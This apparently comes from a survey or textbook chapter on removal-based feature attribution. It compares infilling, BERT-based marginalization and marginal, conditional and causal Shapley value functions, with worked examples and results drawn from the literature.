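Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, fill each gap from the pixels around it:

1. Take a patch of 10 by 10 pixels and the ring around it that completes a square of 14 by 14.
2. Draw ten replacements for the patch from a normal distribution over such squares, given the 96 pixels in the ring.
3. Paste each replacement into the image, run the classifier and average the ten probabilities of the class.
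4. Subtract the log odds of this average from the log odds of the original prediction, where the log odds of a probability $p$ are $\log_2\frac{p}{1-p}$.
5. Move the patch along by one pixel and repeat. Each pixel's score is the average over all the patches that contained it.

A 224-by-224 image has 46,225 such patches, so it requires over 460,000 evaluations. With the networks of the time, one image took 20 to 70 minutes.

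Zintgraf and colleagues also tried marginal sampling, changing only how they chose replacements, which they took from the same place in other images. The marginal maps gave high scores to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours, for instance in a picture of a saxophone, while the conditional maps concentrated more on the object. They show this on example pictures but do not measure the difference.

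*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) compares six fillers on 50,000 photographs. Its method searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction when a filler replaces everything else. One test crops the image to that region and gives a lower, better score to small crops that the classifier still recognizes. The score was 0.836 with average-coloured pixels and −0.021 with an inpainting network. A second test compares the region with a box that people drew around the object. The inpainting network had the highest error of the six, 57.0%, and averaging the surrounding pixels had the lowest, 46.7%. Chang and colleagues reply that a few decisive pixels need not fill a box around the whole object. That is fair, but it means that only the first test supports using the inpainting network.

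Agarwal and Nguyen found a flaw in this set-up. The inpainting network had learned to fill holes in a scene, and when it had to generate a background around a bird, it added feathers and beaks. They used the same network to remove objects instead, in three methods that they otherwise left unchanged. Two of these, the sliding patch and LIME, already existed. The third, the optimized mask, is their own simplified version of an earlier method. They developed it because inpainting had not made the earlier method's maps more accurate in preliminary tests.

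| Method | Original filler | Error in locating the object, original | Error with inpainting | Deletion score, original | Deletion score with inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | Grey | 41.9% | 38.95% | 0.200 | 0.177 |
| LIME | Grey | 28.05% | 26.55% | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| Optimized mask | Blur | 24.4% | 24.03% | 0.153 | 0.131 |

Lower is better in every column. The gains in locating objects are small, and the classifier may rely on pixels outside the object. The deletion scores are better evidence. The deletion test sets the top-ranked pixels to zero, which should favour the methods that fill with grey, yet the inpainting versions still did better. Agarwal and Nguyen also slid a large patch over 1,000 photographs and looked only at positions outside the object. A grey patch changed the probability by 0.09 on average, and an inpainted one by 0.04.

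Another remedy keeps the crude filler and corrects the classifier's outputs. Sridhar and colleagues fit a linear correction that makes predictions on masked inputs match the original predictions. The correction improved the rankings that LIME and SHAP produced on brain scans. But the explanation describes the corrected classifier, and the correction moves outputs toward the original prediction even when the mask has covered the evidence for it.

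### A text method: input marginalization

A classifier gave the review "It's also, clearly, great fun." a probability of 0.979 of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered this to 0.890, so the comma appeared to express praise. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, use this example to argue for filling the gap with likely words. Their method uses BERT, a language model trained to predict hidden words from the text on both sides.

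1. Hide one word and let BERT assign a probability to each of the 30,522 tokens in its vocabulary.
2. Keep the tokens with a probability above 0.00001, on average 791 of them.
3. Put each one into the sentence and run the classifier.
4. Average the outputs, weighted by BERT's probabilities.
5. Subtract the log odds of the average from the log odds of the original prediction.

For a word $x_i$ and the rest of the sentence $x_{-i}$, the fourth step computes

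$$p(c \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{-i})\; p(c \mid w, x_{-i}),$$

where $c$ is the class and $w$ runs over the candidates. This is the conditional value function with one feature missing. The score is therefore the "full" effect from the section on additive functions, measured in log odds.

On film reviews, words that people had tagged as neutral scored 0.053 on average with BERT as the filler, compared with 0.175 when a padding token replaced them. Of the words tagged as positive, 72% were among the ten highest-scoring words in their sentence, compared with 64% with padding. Kim and colleagues also tried drawing words by their overall frequency, which is marginal sampling, but this gave misleading highlights in their examples. Training BERT further on film reviews lowered the score of "film" from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321. The classifier was unchanged,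 so both drops came entirely from BERT getting better at predicting those words.

### When the filler restores the removed part

Suppose the filler puts the original word back with probability $p$. Let $\bar f$ be the classifier's average output over the other candidates. The expected drop in the output is then

$$f(x) - \big[p\,f(x) + (1-p)\,\bar f\,\big] = (1-p)\,\big[f(x) - \bar f\,\big].$$

An output between 0 and 1 can therefore drop by at most $1-p$, however much the classifier depends on the word. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Double Trouble* with a sentence about people preparing "hot air balloons". BERT restores "hot" with a probability of 0.9997, and the word's score stayed near zero even after they randomized the classifier's last layer three times. BERT's first guess was often the missing word, at rates of 49%, 60% and 65% in three datasets.

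Pham and colleagues write that highly predictable words always score near zero, which is slightly too strong when scores are measured in log odds. If a word has probability $p = 0.98$ and any other word would lower the output from 0.95 to 0.05, the score is 0.47, compared with 8.5 if the word were always replaced by a different one. If the output would fall from 0.9999 to 0.0001, the score is still 7.7.

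Deletion also has difficulty with redundancy, because if a classifier needs only one of two words, deleting either one changes nothing. The table compares two imaginary classifiers and gives the scores of "hot" and "air" in plain probabilities. The example uses a filler that restores a missing word 98% of the time if the other is present. If both are missing, it restores both 1% of the time and otherwise neither.

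| The classifier outputs 1 if the text contains | Removal | Removing one word at a time | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hot" | Deletion | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| "hot" | Filling from context | 0.02 and 0 | 0.505 and 0.485 |
| "hot" or "air" | Deletion | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| "hot" or "air" | Filling from context | 0 and 0 | 0.495 and 0.495 |

Shapley values avoid the zeros because they include the case where both words are missing. But when missing words are filled in from context, Shapley values barely distinguish a classifier that reads only "hot" from one that accepts either word.

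Pham and colleagues tested whether realistic filling is worth this drawback. They scored words by removing them one at a time under each of four removal rules, then removed the top-scoring words step by step and averaged the classifier's confidence. A lower average is better.

| Removal rule in the explanation | Film reviews, test deletes words | Film reviews, test uses BERT | Sentence pairs, test deletes words | Sentence pairs, test uses BERT |
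|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.424 | 0.507 | 0.251 | 0.333 |
| Padding token | 0.437 | 0.497 | 0.280 | 0.324 |
| Unknown-word token | 0.446 | 0.505 | 0.374 | 0.364 |
| BERT | 0.473 | 0.492 | 0.391 | 0.282 |

Each explanation method scores best when the test removes words the same way the method does. Kim and colleagues had reported only the BERT version of the test and had left plain deletion out of their comparison.

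A fairer test also removes the top-scoring words from the training data and retrains the classifier. The more its accuracy falls, the better the explanation. In six such comparisons on film reviews, the only significant difference favoured deletion, with accuracy falling to 74.6% using scores from deletion and to 76.2% using scores from BERT filling. Deleting a single word lowers the classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 percentage points, but LIME deletes about half the words at once, which lowers it by 16 to 26 points. When Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill LIME's gaps, LIME did slightly but consistently better in the retraining tests, though its highlights agreed no better with those of human annotators. Realistic filling therefore seems more useful for methods that remove many parts together, including SHAP.

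### What an additive model of images leaves out

*InstaSHAP* approaches redundancy through the link between Shapley values and additive models. KernelSHAP fits a new set of scores to the on/off switches of every explained input. InstaSHAP trains a single additive model for all inputs by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\,v_x(S) - \sum_{i \in S} g_i(x_i)\Big]^2,$$

where $v_x(S)$ is the conditional value function for input $x$, shifted so that it is zero when no features are known, and the subsets $S$ follow KernelSHAP's weights. Each curve $g_i$ depends on one feature and counts only when that feature is kept. After training, one pass through the model gives all the scores.

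The curves equal the Shapley values only if the value function has no interaction terms. Otherwise a feature's score also depends on the other features, so no curve of one variable can reproduce it. In that case, InstaSHAP can add terms for pairs or larger groups of features. Ordinary SHAP splits these terms among the features and reports only the resulting scores, so a user can't tell whether a score includes part of a redundant or a synergistic interaction.

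To find out how much this matters for images, the paper compares networks that classify bird photographs into 200 species or 37 families. The additive networks sum contributions from single patches or small blocks of adjacent patches.

| Network | Accuracy, species | Accuracy, families |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, unrestricted | 65.0% | 81.8% |
| Sum over single patches | 33.2% | 53.7% |
| Sum over blocks of 2 by 2 patches | 45.8% | 66.3% |
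| Sum over blocks of 3 by 3 patches | 46.8% | 66.8% |

*InstaSHAP* takes the gap as strong evidence that SHAP oversimplifies the unrestricted network. Redundancy cannot be the cause, because an additive model can fit $x_1 + x_2$ perfectly however strongly the two features are correlated. Interactions between patches are a likelier cause, for instance if the same beak indicates one species when the wing is striped and another when it is not. Larger blocks close less than half of the gap for species, so the remaining interactions may involve distant patches. The additive networks may also be harder to train, and the paper acknowledges that a different design could do better. They were trained on the task itself rather than on the ResNet's outputs, so the comparison measures only indirectly how far the ResNet is from additive.

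The same reasoning applies to the paper's example of redundancy, in which models predict the tree species on a plot of land. Altitude and soil type overlap as predictors because some soils occur only at high altitudes. A network reached 80.4% accuracy, a purely additive model 72.4%, and an additive model with some interaction terms 82.2%. The overlap does not explain why the purely additive model scored eight percentage points below the network.

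### Replacement in tests on language models

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) holds the explanations of seven language models fixed and changes only how the test removes words. The test keeps the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and either deletes the rest or replaces them with tokens from other texts. An explanation wins if its tokens preserve more of the prediction than a random set of the same size.

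On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, scores based on Llama 3.2's attention weights won 86.4% of comparisons under deletion but 42.6% under replacement. Gradient scores won 83.7% and 83.4%, so which explanation looks better depends on the removal method. On long film reviews, Llama's attention scores instead rose from 71.3% under deletion to 91.8% under replacement. Most differences were much smaller. In 5 of 28 comparisons of attention scores, changing the removal method moved the result across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence.

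Neither form of removal uses the context. The replacements turn "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" into "gorgeous a seductive an", which is hardly more natural than the deleted version. They are closer to marginal sampling than to BERT's fillers. The experiment therefore shows that tests of explanations depend on the replacement, but it doesn't show whether filling in words based on context would improve them. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) advises comparing methods only when they use the same replacements.

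*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) still replaces words with a fixed placeholder, the mask token, and describes this as free of off-distribution artefacts. Kim and colleagues had ruled out the same token because the classifiers they explained had not been trained on inputs containing it. Basu and Chakraborty did not use it for text-generating models because it led to degenerate outputs.

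## The arguments for marginal, conditional and causal sampling

Greying out part of a photograph produces an off-distribution input, but filling the gap from its surroundings can restore the evidence you are trying to remove. Researchers who explain tabular models have argued over the same trade-off since 2019. That year, Janzing and colleagues defended marginal sampling, partly in response to Aas, Jullum and Løland, who had developed better ways to sample conditionally.

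### Marginal sampling as an experiment on the model

A model is a program, and its inputs cause its output. Janzing and colleagues argue that to find out what one input contributes, we should set it to a value and see what the program returns, rather than observe cases that already have that value. If a hidden common cause raises both income and debt, selecting applicants with high incomes also selects applicants with high debts, so the change in the average score mixes the influence of both fields. Typing a high income into the form leaves the debt field unchanged, which is why this kind of intervention amounts to marginal sampling. The argument requires only that the inputs determine the output, not any knowledge of how income and debt affect each other in the world.

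A feature that the program never reads must then score zero, since setting it changes nothing. Conditional sampling breaks this rule. Janzing and colleagues consider two binary features that always agree, each equal to 1 half the time, and the model $f = x_1$. At the input (1, 1), the unused $x_2$ gets a conditional score of 0.25, the same as $x_1$.

They support the argument with an experiment on smartphone motion data. They picked four features at random, trained a linear model to predict one from the other three, and repeated this 1,000 times. Conditional scores were farther than marginal scores from the "true" contribution, which they defined as the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. But for a linear model that quantity is the marginal Shapley value, so the marginal scores were bound to be closer to it. The experiment measures how far apart the two kinds of score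 are but can't show which is right.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, goes further and calls conditional sampling fundamentally unsound. Rozenfeld starts from a causal variant of Shapley values that adds features in only one order, with causes before effects. Take $f = x_1$ again, now with normal features, a correlation of 0.8 and the input (1, 2). If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, $x_1$ is added first, and the scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 and 0. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, $x_2$ is added first, and the scores are −0.6 and 1.6. The ordinary conditional Shapley values, 0.2 and 0.8, are the average of the two pairs. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional sampling treats each feature as a cause of the other and so confuses correlation with causation.

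The averaging proves little by itself, because with two features every Shapley value is an average over the two orders, whatever the value function. The value function gives Rozenfeld a better argument. In the loan example, the conditional value with only income known is 2.5, which is also the effect of raising a person's real income if income drives debt. The conditional value with only debt known is 1, which is the effect of raising a person's real debt only if debt drives income. Unless causation is circular, these two conditions can't both hold, so the conditional values can't all be effects of interventions. They can still all be correct predictions, since someone who knows only that an applicant has a debt of 2 should expect a score of 1. Rozenfeld's conclusion follows if an explanation has to report causes, which the paper assumes.

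### Inputs that never occur

The main objection to marginal sampling is that it evaluates the model on inputs that nobody will ever submit. Rozenfeld, who defends marginal sampling, gives the example of a driving licence held by someone under 16. Kumar and colleagues, in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a dataset whose third feature is the product of the first two. When marginal sampling keeps the first two and draws the third from other cases, the third almost never equals their product. Nothing in training pushes the model towards sensible outputs for such inputs, but those outputs still affect the scores.

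Hiabu and colleagues note that, as a result, two models can give the same output for every input in the data and still get different SHAP values. The example with two binary features that are always equal shows how much the values can differ. The three models below give the same output for every real case and differ only at (1, 0), which never occurs.

| Model | Output at (1, 0) | Marginal scores at (1, 1) | Conditional scores at (1, 1) |
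|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| $x_1x_2$ | 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| $x_1$, except at (1, 0) | 5 | 1.5 and −1 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

If the output at (1, 0) is $1 + K$, the marginal scores are $0.5 + K/4$ and $-K/4$. Choosing $K$ can therefore give $x_2$ any score without changing the prediction for any real input.

A dishonest developer can exploit the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP generates to hide a model's discrimination. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated on a protected feature for realistic inputs but behaved differently on the artificial ones, so the resulting explanations made the models look fair.

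Rozenfeld replies that these problems are practical ones, due to sparse data or poor extrapolation, and that one can often remedy them at least in part. That is reasonable for rare combinations, since the model could be trained on more of them, but no one can collect data on impossible combinations. Another defence is that the scores in the table describe the models correctly, since the second model does respond to $x_2$. This information would be useful to an engineer worried about a corrupted data feed, but less useful to an applicant whose data are correct.

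### Explanations that respect the data

Aas and colleagues take SHAP's original definition, the conditional expectation, as the right target, as do Christopher Frye and colleagues in several papers. On this view, Aas and colleagues were fixing an approximation that fails when features depend on each other. Frye and colleagues object to marginal sampling because it relies on what they call "impossible data points".

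The last column of the table contains the best argument for conditional sampling. If two models give every real person the same decision, it is odd for their explanations to differ. Conditional sampling guarantees that the explanations are the same, because its value function depends only on the model's outputs for inputs that occur.

Another reason to use the correlations is that a feature can carry information about a prediction through other features. Chen and colleagues' 2022 survey gives the example of a model that uses body-mass index but not weight. Learning someone's weight changes the index we should expect, and therefore the prediction we should expect. Weight is therefore important if "important" means informative about the prediction.

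Conditional sampling requires estimating the conditional distributions, and this extra modelling can go badly wrong, as the experiments on tabular data showed.

### Credit for features that the model ignores

Conditional sampling can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on American health-survey data to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body-mass index. Marginal scores for the index were zero. Conditional scores gave it noticeable importance and reduced the importance of the four features the model used. When they explained the same model without listing the index as a feature, its credit went back to those four features.

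Kumar and colleagues call the question of whether this is a defect the indirect influence debate. Merrick and Taly consider it paradoxical for a feature to receive credit when changing it can't change the output. Philip Adler and colleagues, who study how to audit models, argue by contrast that if one can predict a feature from the others, the model has access to the information in it.

An auditor may have good reason to agree with Adler. Suppose a bank deletes ethnicity from its data but keeps the postcode, and the two are strongly correlated. Redlining, in which lenders refused loans to whole neighbourhoods, followed this pattern. A marginal explanation gives ethnicity a score of zero, which describes the program accurately but doesn't help the auditor. A conditional explanation gives ethnicity a share of the postcode's influence. In the earlier formula for a model that uses only $x_1$,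 that share is $rx_2/2$, which grows with the correlation $r$ and is zero when the two are uncorrelated.

Such a score can help the auditor decide where to look, but it doesn't show why the bank uses a feature. The formula contains only the correlation, so ethnicity would get the same credit if the model used income and income were equally correlated with ethnicity. Chen and colleagues note that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find proxies in a case like this. The score also depends on the software. TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for tree ensembles, has a conditional version that infers the dependence between features from the trees. Kumar and colleagues point out that this version gives no credit to a feature that the trees never use, which would include the deleted ethnicity feature.

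The scores also depend on which features the auditor lists. Kumar and colleagues consider a feature B and an exact copy of it, C. If the model is $x_Ax_B$, where A and B are independent and average zero, and the product is 6 at the input being explained, then A and B each score 3 when only they are listed. When C is listed too, the conditional scores are 4 for A and 1 each for B and C. The copy changes no prediction, yet B and C together now score 2, where B alone scored 3. If B is a protected feature and C a harmless-looking duplicate, two audits of the same model could reach different conclusions depending on whether they list C. The marginal scores would stay at 3 for A and 3 for B, with 0 for C.

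### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues (2020) propose that the choice should depend on the goal, with marginal sampling used to be "true to the model" and conditional sampling to be "true to the data". They illustrate each with a case study.

In the first experiment, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, set up to ten of them to their average values one at a time in that order, and recorded the predicted log odds of default. Following the marginal ranking lowered the log odds much further than following the conditional ranking, because the conditional ranking placed features that the model barely used near the top.

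The test favors the marginal ranking by construction, so this result was almost inevitable. A logistic regression is linear on the log-odds scale, where a feature's marginal score is exactly the change produced by setting that feature to its average. The test is still a useful illustration, because an applicant who wants to know which entries on the form hurt them is asking for that quantity. It is less clear that knowing this quantity helps the applicant act, since people can't set their age to the average, and paying off a debt may change their savings as well.

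In the second study, Chen and colleagues took gene activity measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and simulated a drug response as the summed activity of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero, on 1,000 genes that included the 40. Ranking genes by the average size of their conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal scores, at every position in the list.

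This happens because the Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and the one it keeps may not be the gene that drives the response. Marginal scores are zero for the dropped genes, since the model doesn't use them. Conditional scores spread the credit across the whole group, including the gene that drives the response, even if the Lasso dropped it.

Changing the model can also fix this. Chen and colleagues replaced the Lasso with an elastic net, whose penalty lets correlated genes share the weight, and explained it with marginal scores. This recovered the true genes about as well as the Lasso with conditional scores. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop. The study therefore gives good reason to spread credit among correlated genes, but less reason to do so through the sampling rule. The simulated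 response was also a plain sum, so the study doesn't show how either approach would perform if the genes interacted.

The biologist in this example wants to know which genes cause the response. Conditional scores can shorten the list of candidates, but genes that are only correlated with a cause also receive credit, and distinguishing them from the causes requires causal knowledge.

### Causal Shapley values

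Heskes and colleagues intervene on the real feature instead of the entry in the form. The value function must then account for how the features affect one another, as Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics explain in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023). Setting a feature changes its effects but not its causes.

The model $f = x_1$, with a correlation of 0.8 and the input (1, 2), shows how causal sampling treats unused features. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, or if a third factor causes both, then setting $x_2$ leaves $x_1$ at its average, and the scores are 1 and 0, as under marginal sampling. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, then setting $x_2$ to 2 raises the expected $x_1$ to 1.6, and the scores are 0.2 and 0.8, as under conditional sampling. An unused feature gets credit only if it influences a feature that the model uses. Causal sampling therefore gives the auditor a more specific answer,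 provided that the auditor knows whether ethnicity affects where people live or something else explains the link.

That proviso is the main drawback, because the user must know which features cause which and where hidden common causes might exist, and must be able to calculate the effects of interventions from data collected without any. In their 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues recommend marginal and conditional sampling over causal methods because the causal graph, the diagram of what causes what, is unknown in the vast majority of applications.

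Asymmetric Shapley values, the variant in Rozenfeld's argument, require less causal knowledge, because the user can supply whatever part of the causal order is known. Frye, Rowat and Feige keep conditional sampling in this method but average only over orders in which known causes precede their effects. In the example with the copied feature, if C is an effect of B, it always comes after B, adds nothing and scores zero. A then scores 4 and B scores 2, instead of the 3 each had before the copy, because A comes after B in two of the three orders that place B before C, and all three count equally. This example contradicts Kumar and colleagues, who write that A and B keep their earlier scores. They also consider it a serious limitation that such scores depend so strongly on the knowledge supplied. Rozenfeld answers that methods that leave out causal assumptions still make them implicitly through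 the sampling rule.

### A worked example with a collider

All the methods so far explain a model's output. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, instead study how features relate to the outcome itself, such as whether a patient has diabetes. They show that conditional scores can mislead even when the prediction is as good as possible.

In their example, a patient has eaten breakfast before a blood glucose test. The measured glucose is

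$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate eaten, $Y$ is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes and 0 for the others, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Carbohydrate averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25 and has nothing to do with diabetes. Glucose is a "collider", a variable with two causes that meet in it. Two independent causes become dependent once we know their common effect: if glucose is high and breakfast was small, diabetes becomes more likely, while a large breakfast explains the reading away.

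Take a patient with a glucose of 140 and a carbohydrate intake of 100. Bayes' rule gives these probabilities of diabetes:

| What is known | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15 |
| Breakfast | 0.15 |
| Glucose | 0.61 |
| Glucose and breakfast | 0.02 |

The conditional Shapley value of breakfast is −0.30, the average of the change when breakfast becomes known first (0) and the change when it becomes known second (−0.59). The value for glucose is 0.17. Someone who reads these values as statements about health would conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

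Martin and Haufe's remedy is to keep observing the feature under study but to intervene on the others, which they call its context. For feature $j$ and a set of other features $S$, cc-Shapley averages

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)]$$

with the usual Shapley weights. Forcing glucose to 140, say with an infusion, would reveal nothing about whether breakfast or diabetes had raised it. Breakfast would then remain uninformative about diabetes, so both of its terms are zero and so is its score. For glucose, the context is breakfast. Nothing in the example causes breakfast, so setting it and observing it have the same consequences, and glucose keeps its score of 0.17.

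A medical researcher would want breakfast treated this way, but the result is an odd explanation of this patient's prediction. The two measurements together lower the probability of diabetes from 15% to 2%, yet the cc-Shapley scores of 0.17 and 0 suggest a raised risk. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that their scores generally don't add up to the prediction minus the average, because the method treats the feature under study differently from its context. The conditional scores do add up, to −0.13, and breakfast's score of −0.30 correctly reflects that the large breakfast is the reason not to worry about the glucose reading.

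Other causal methods give different answers. The related do-Shapley values, which count only effects on the outcome, are zero for both features because neither glucose nor breakfast causes diabetes. When Martin and Haufe applied the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues to a trained model, breakfast got a negative score. They call this a false indication, although it accurately describes the model, which lowers its prediction when carbohydrate rises and glucose stays the same.

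They also tested the method on measurements of eight proteins whose causal relations are known from earlier research. Taken by itself, the level of the protein PKC had a slightly positive association with the target protein. Its conditional scores were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley scores stayed slightly positive. This fits their account, because several colliders link PKC to the target. But nobody knows the right scores for these data, so the test shows only that cc-Shapley stays closer than conditional scores to the one-feature association, a result its design makes likely.

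cc-Shapley requires more causal information than the other methods. The user must have a causal graph that includes the outcome as well as the features, and must assume that no hidden common causes are at work. Algorithms can recover the graph from data in special cases, such as linear relations with noise that isn't normally distributed. Otherwise it usually takes expert knowledge. The method then fits two predictive models for every feature and every context, and it doesn't suit images, where a given pixel has no fixed meaning.

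### Discarding the unrealistic draws

Taufiq and colleagues look for a compromise between marginal and conditional sampling that doesn't require a causal graph. They intervene on the model's inputs, as Janzing and colleagues do, but count only the results that fall inside a region $R$ of realistic inputs:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \;\big|\; (x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in R\big].$$

In practice, one draws the missing features from the whole population, asks a classifier whether each completed input looks realistic, and averages the model's outputs over those that pass. The region might be the smallest one that holds 99.9% of the data. (The general definition also allows interventions on real features, which would require a graph.)

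The restricted scores don't depend on the model's behaviour outside $R$, so nobody can manipulate them by changing that behaviour. To test this, Taufiq and colleagues used data on criminal defendants and on crime in American communities. Their classifiers used only race (or a community's racial composition) for realistic inputs and two invented columns for all others. Marginal explanations ranked an invented column first more often than race. So did conditional explanations, because the invented columns were correlated with race. The restricted scores ranked race first in most cases and never ranked an invented column first. The test was favourable because the explanation used the same region as the manipulation, whereas an attacker could draw the boundary elsewhere.

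The restriction gives up part of what made marginal sampling attractive, because a feature the model doesn't use can now get a nonzero score. With the two binary features that always agree, the only realistic inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). For $f = x_1$ at (1, 1), once either feature is known, every draw that survives the restriction has both equal to 1. Both features therefore score 0.25, as under conditional sampling, even though $f$ ignores $x_2$. Taufiq and colleagues prove that an unused feature scores zero if the region is a box, meaning that each feature's range doesn't depend on the values of the others, but correlated data do not fill a box.

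The loss is smaller when the dependence is weaker. In one simulation, the features had a correlation of 0.85 and the model used only $x_1$. The unused $x_2$ had the larger score for 4% of inputs under the restricted method, over 30% under conditional sampling and none under marginal sampling. The model was then changed to respond strongly to $x_2$, but only outside the region. After this change, $x_2$ had the larger score for more than half of the inputs under marginal sampling and about 10% under the restricted method. The restricted scores would not have changed if the region had been exact, so the rise from 4% to 10% probably reflects errors in estimating it.

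The user also has to choose the size of the region. A large region brings back the marginal scores and their weakness, while a small one discards many draws and moves the scores away from the effect of setting an input. The definition also fails if realistic draws have probability zero. In the dataset whose third feature is the product of the first two, a randomly drawn third value almost never equals the product exactly, so the user has to widen the region until values close to the product count as realistic.

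### Different questions and different facts

Much of this dispute is about what an explanation should describe rather than about facts. Given the model $f = x_1$ and the correlation, Janzing and Aas would agree on both the marginal and the conditional scores. They disagree about whether an explanation should describe the program or the information in its inputs, and an experiment can't decide that. The smartphone and credit tests seemed to decide it because each scored the methods against the marginal answer. Sarpong and Commey conclude in their survey that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

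The preference need not be arbitrary, because it can depend on the question someone wants answered. A developer who wants to know which fields the program uses needs marginal scores, while an auditor who wants to know what the predictions reveal about ethnicity needs conditional ones. Someone who wants to know how the bank's score would change if a person's income actually rose needs a causal graph of the features, and a doctor who wants to know what a measurement indicates about a disease may need a graph that includes the disease. Calling conditional sampling "unsound" or credit to unused features "paradoxical" makes sense only after choosing one of these questions.

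Other disagreements are factual, and evidence can settle them. One is how much marginal scores depend on chance differences in training. A user can retrain the model several times and compare the outputs on the marginal draws. If equally accurate versions agree on real cases but not on the draws, the scores depend on behaviour that the data do not determine. Another is whether a conditional estimate is accurate, which a simulation with a known distribution can test. A third is whether one variable causes another, such as whether income drives debt or a gene drives a drug response. A laboratory can alter the gene and measure the response, but until someone has done so, the reliability of a causal explanation depends on whether its assumed graph is correct.

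## Choosing regions in which explanations agree

Marginal and conditional sampling give different scores only when features depend on each other, and how strongly they do varies with the region. For example, income and debt are almost unrelated among applicants whose incomes and debts both fall within narrow ranges. A method that compares the input being explained only with cases from such a region therefore gives nearly the same scores under either kind of sampling.

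### Why correlation fades in a small box

Take two standard normal features with correlation $r$, and keep only the cases within a distance $h$ of some centre on each feature. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the distances from the centre. The logarithm of the density is a constant, plus terms in $u_1$ alone, plus terms in $u_2$ alone, plus

$$k\,u_1u_2, \qquad k = \frac{r}{1-r^2}.$$

The terms in a single feature become separate factors of the density, so they create no dependence. Only the product links the two features. In a small box the rest of the density is nearly flat and $e^{k u_1u_2}$ is close to $1 + k u_1u_2$. For a feature spread evenly between $-h$ and $h$, the average of $u^2$ is $h^2/3$. To leading order, the covariance is therefore $k(h^2/3)^2$, and dividing by the variance $h^2/3$ gives the correlation inside the box:

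$$\frac{r}{1-r^2}\cdot\frac{h^2}{3}.$$

With $r = 0.8$ and $h = 0.2$, this is about 0.03. For normal features, $k$ is the same everywhere, so the box can be anywhere. For other smooth densities, $k$ is the mixed second derivative of the log density at the centre of the box. The sides have to be parallel to the axes, because a long box tilted along the diagonal would itself make the features correlated.

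For the sum $x_1 + x_2$, the spurious interaction over the whole population was $-r$ times the sum. The same formula holds approximately inside the box if we use the local correlation and measure each feature from its average in the box. The interaction is 3% of the sum there, instead of 80%. Real interactions shrink too. For example, the part of $x_1x_2$ that doesn't split into separate effects is $u_1u_2$, which is at most 0.04 in this box.

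However, a box this small contains few cases. Out of 1,000 cases, about 41 fall in the box around the average and about 4 in the one around (1, 2). With ten independent features, even the box around the average would contain only one case in 100 million.

Near-duplicate features are an exception. At $r = 0.999$, $k$ is about 500, and $h$ has to shrink to 0.013 to bring the correlation down to 0.03, while for exact copies no box works. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) points out that under conditional importance measures, two highly dependent features can both get very low scores, because each contains the other's information. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* develops an approach that avoids this problem by scoring such features together as a group.

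### Earlier regional methods

Regional methods avoid tiny boxes by searching for large regions in which the model is simple or the features are nearly unrelated. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, do this for one feature at a time. They trace how each case's prediction changes as that feature varies and the others stay fixed, then split the data so that the curves in each region have similar shapes. They prove that differences in shape come only from interactions with the chosen feature.

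In the simulated function, the slope for $x_2$ is −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on whether $x_1$ is positive and whether $x_3$ is zero. The four combinations are equally common, so the average curve has a slope of 4, which matches none of them. Splitting on $x_3$ and then on $x_1$ gives four regions, and the average curve within each region has the correct slope.

REPID produces different regions for each feature, which makes the results hard to combine. GADGET, which Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) describe in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, finds one set of regions for several features and also works with SHAP scores. In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024) use FD-Trees to search for regions where the model is nearly additive. One of their examples is the two-regime model, where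 the ignored feature's SHAP score falls to zero once the comparison cases all come from one regime. Their tree learned from the data to split at 0.02, close to the true threshold of 0.

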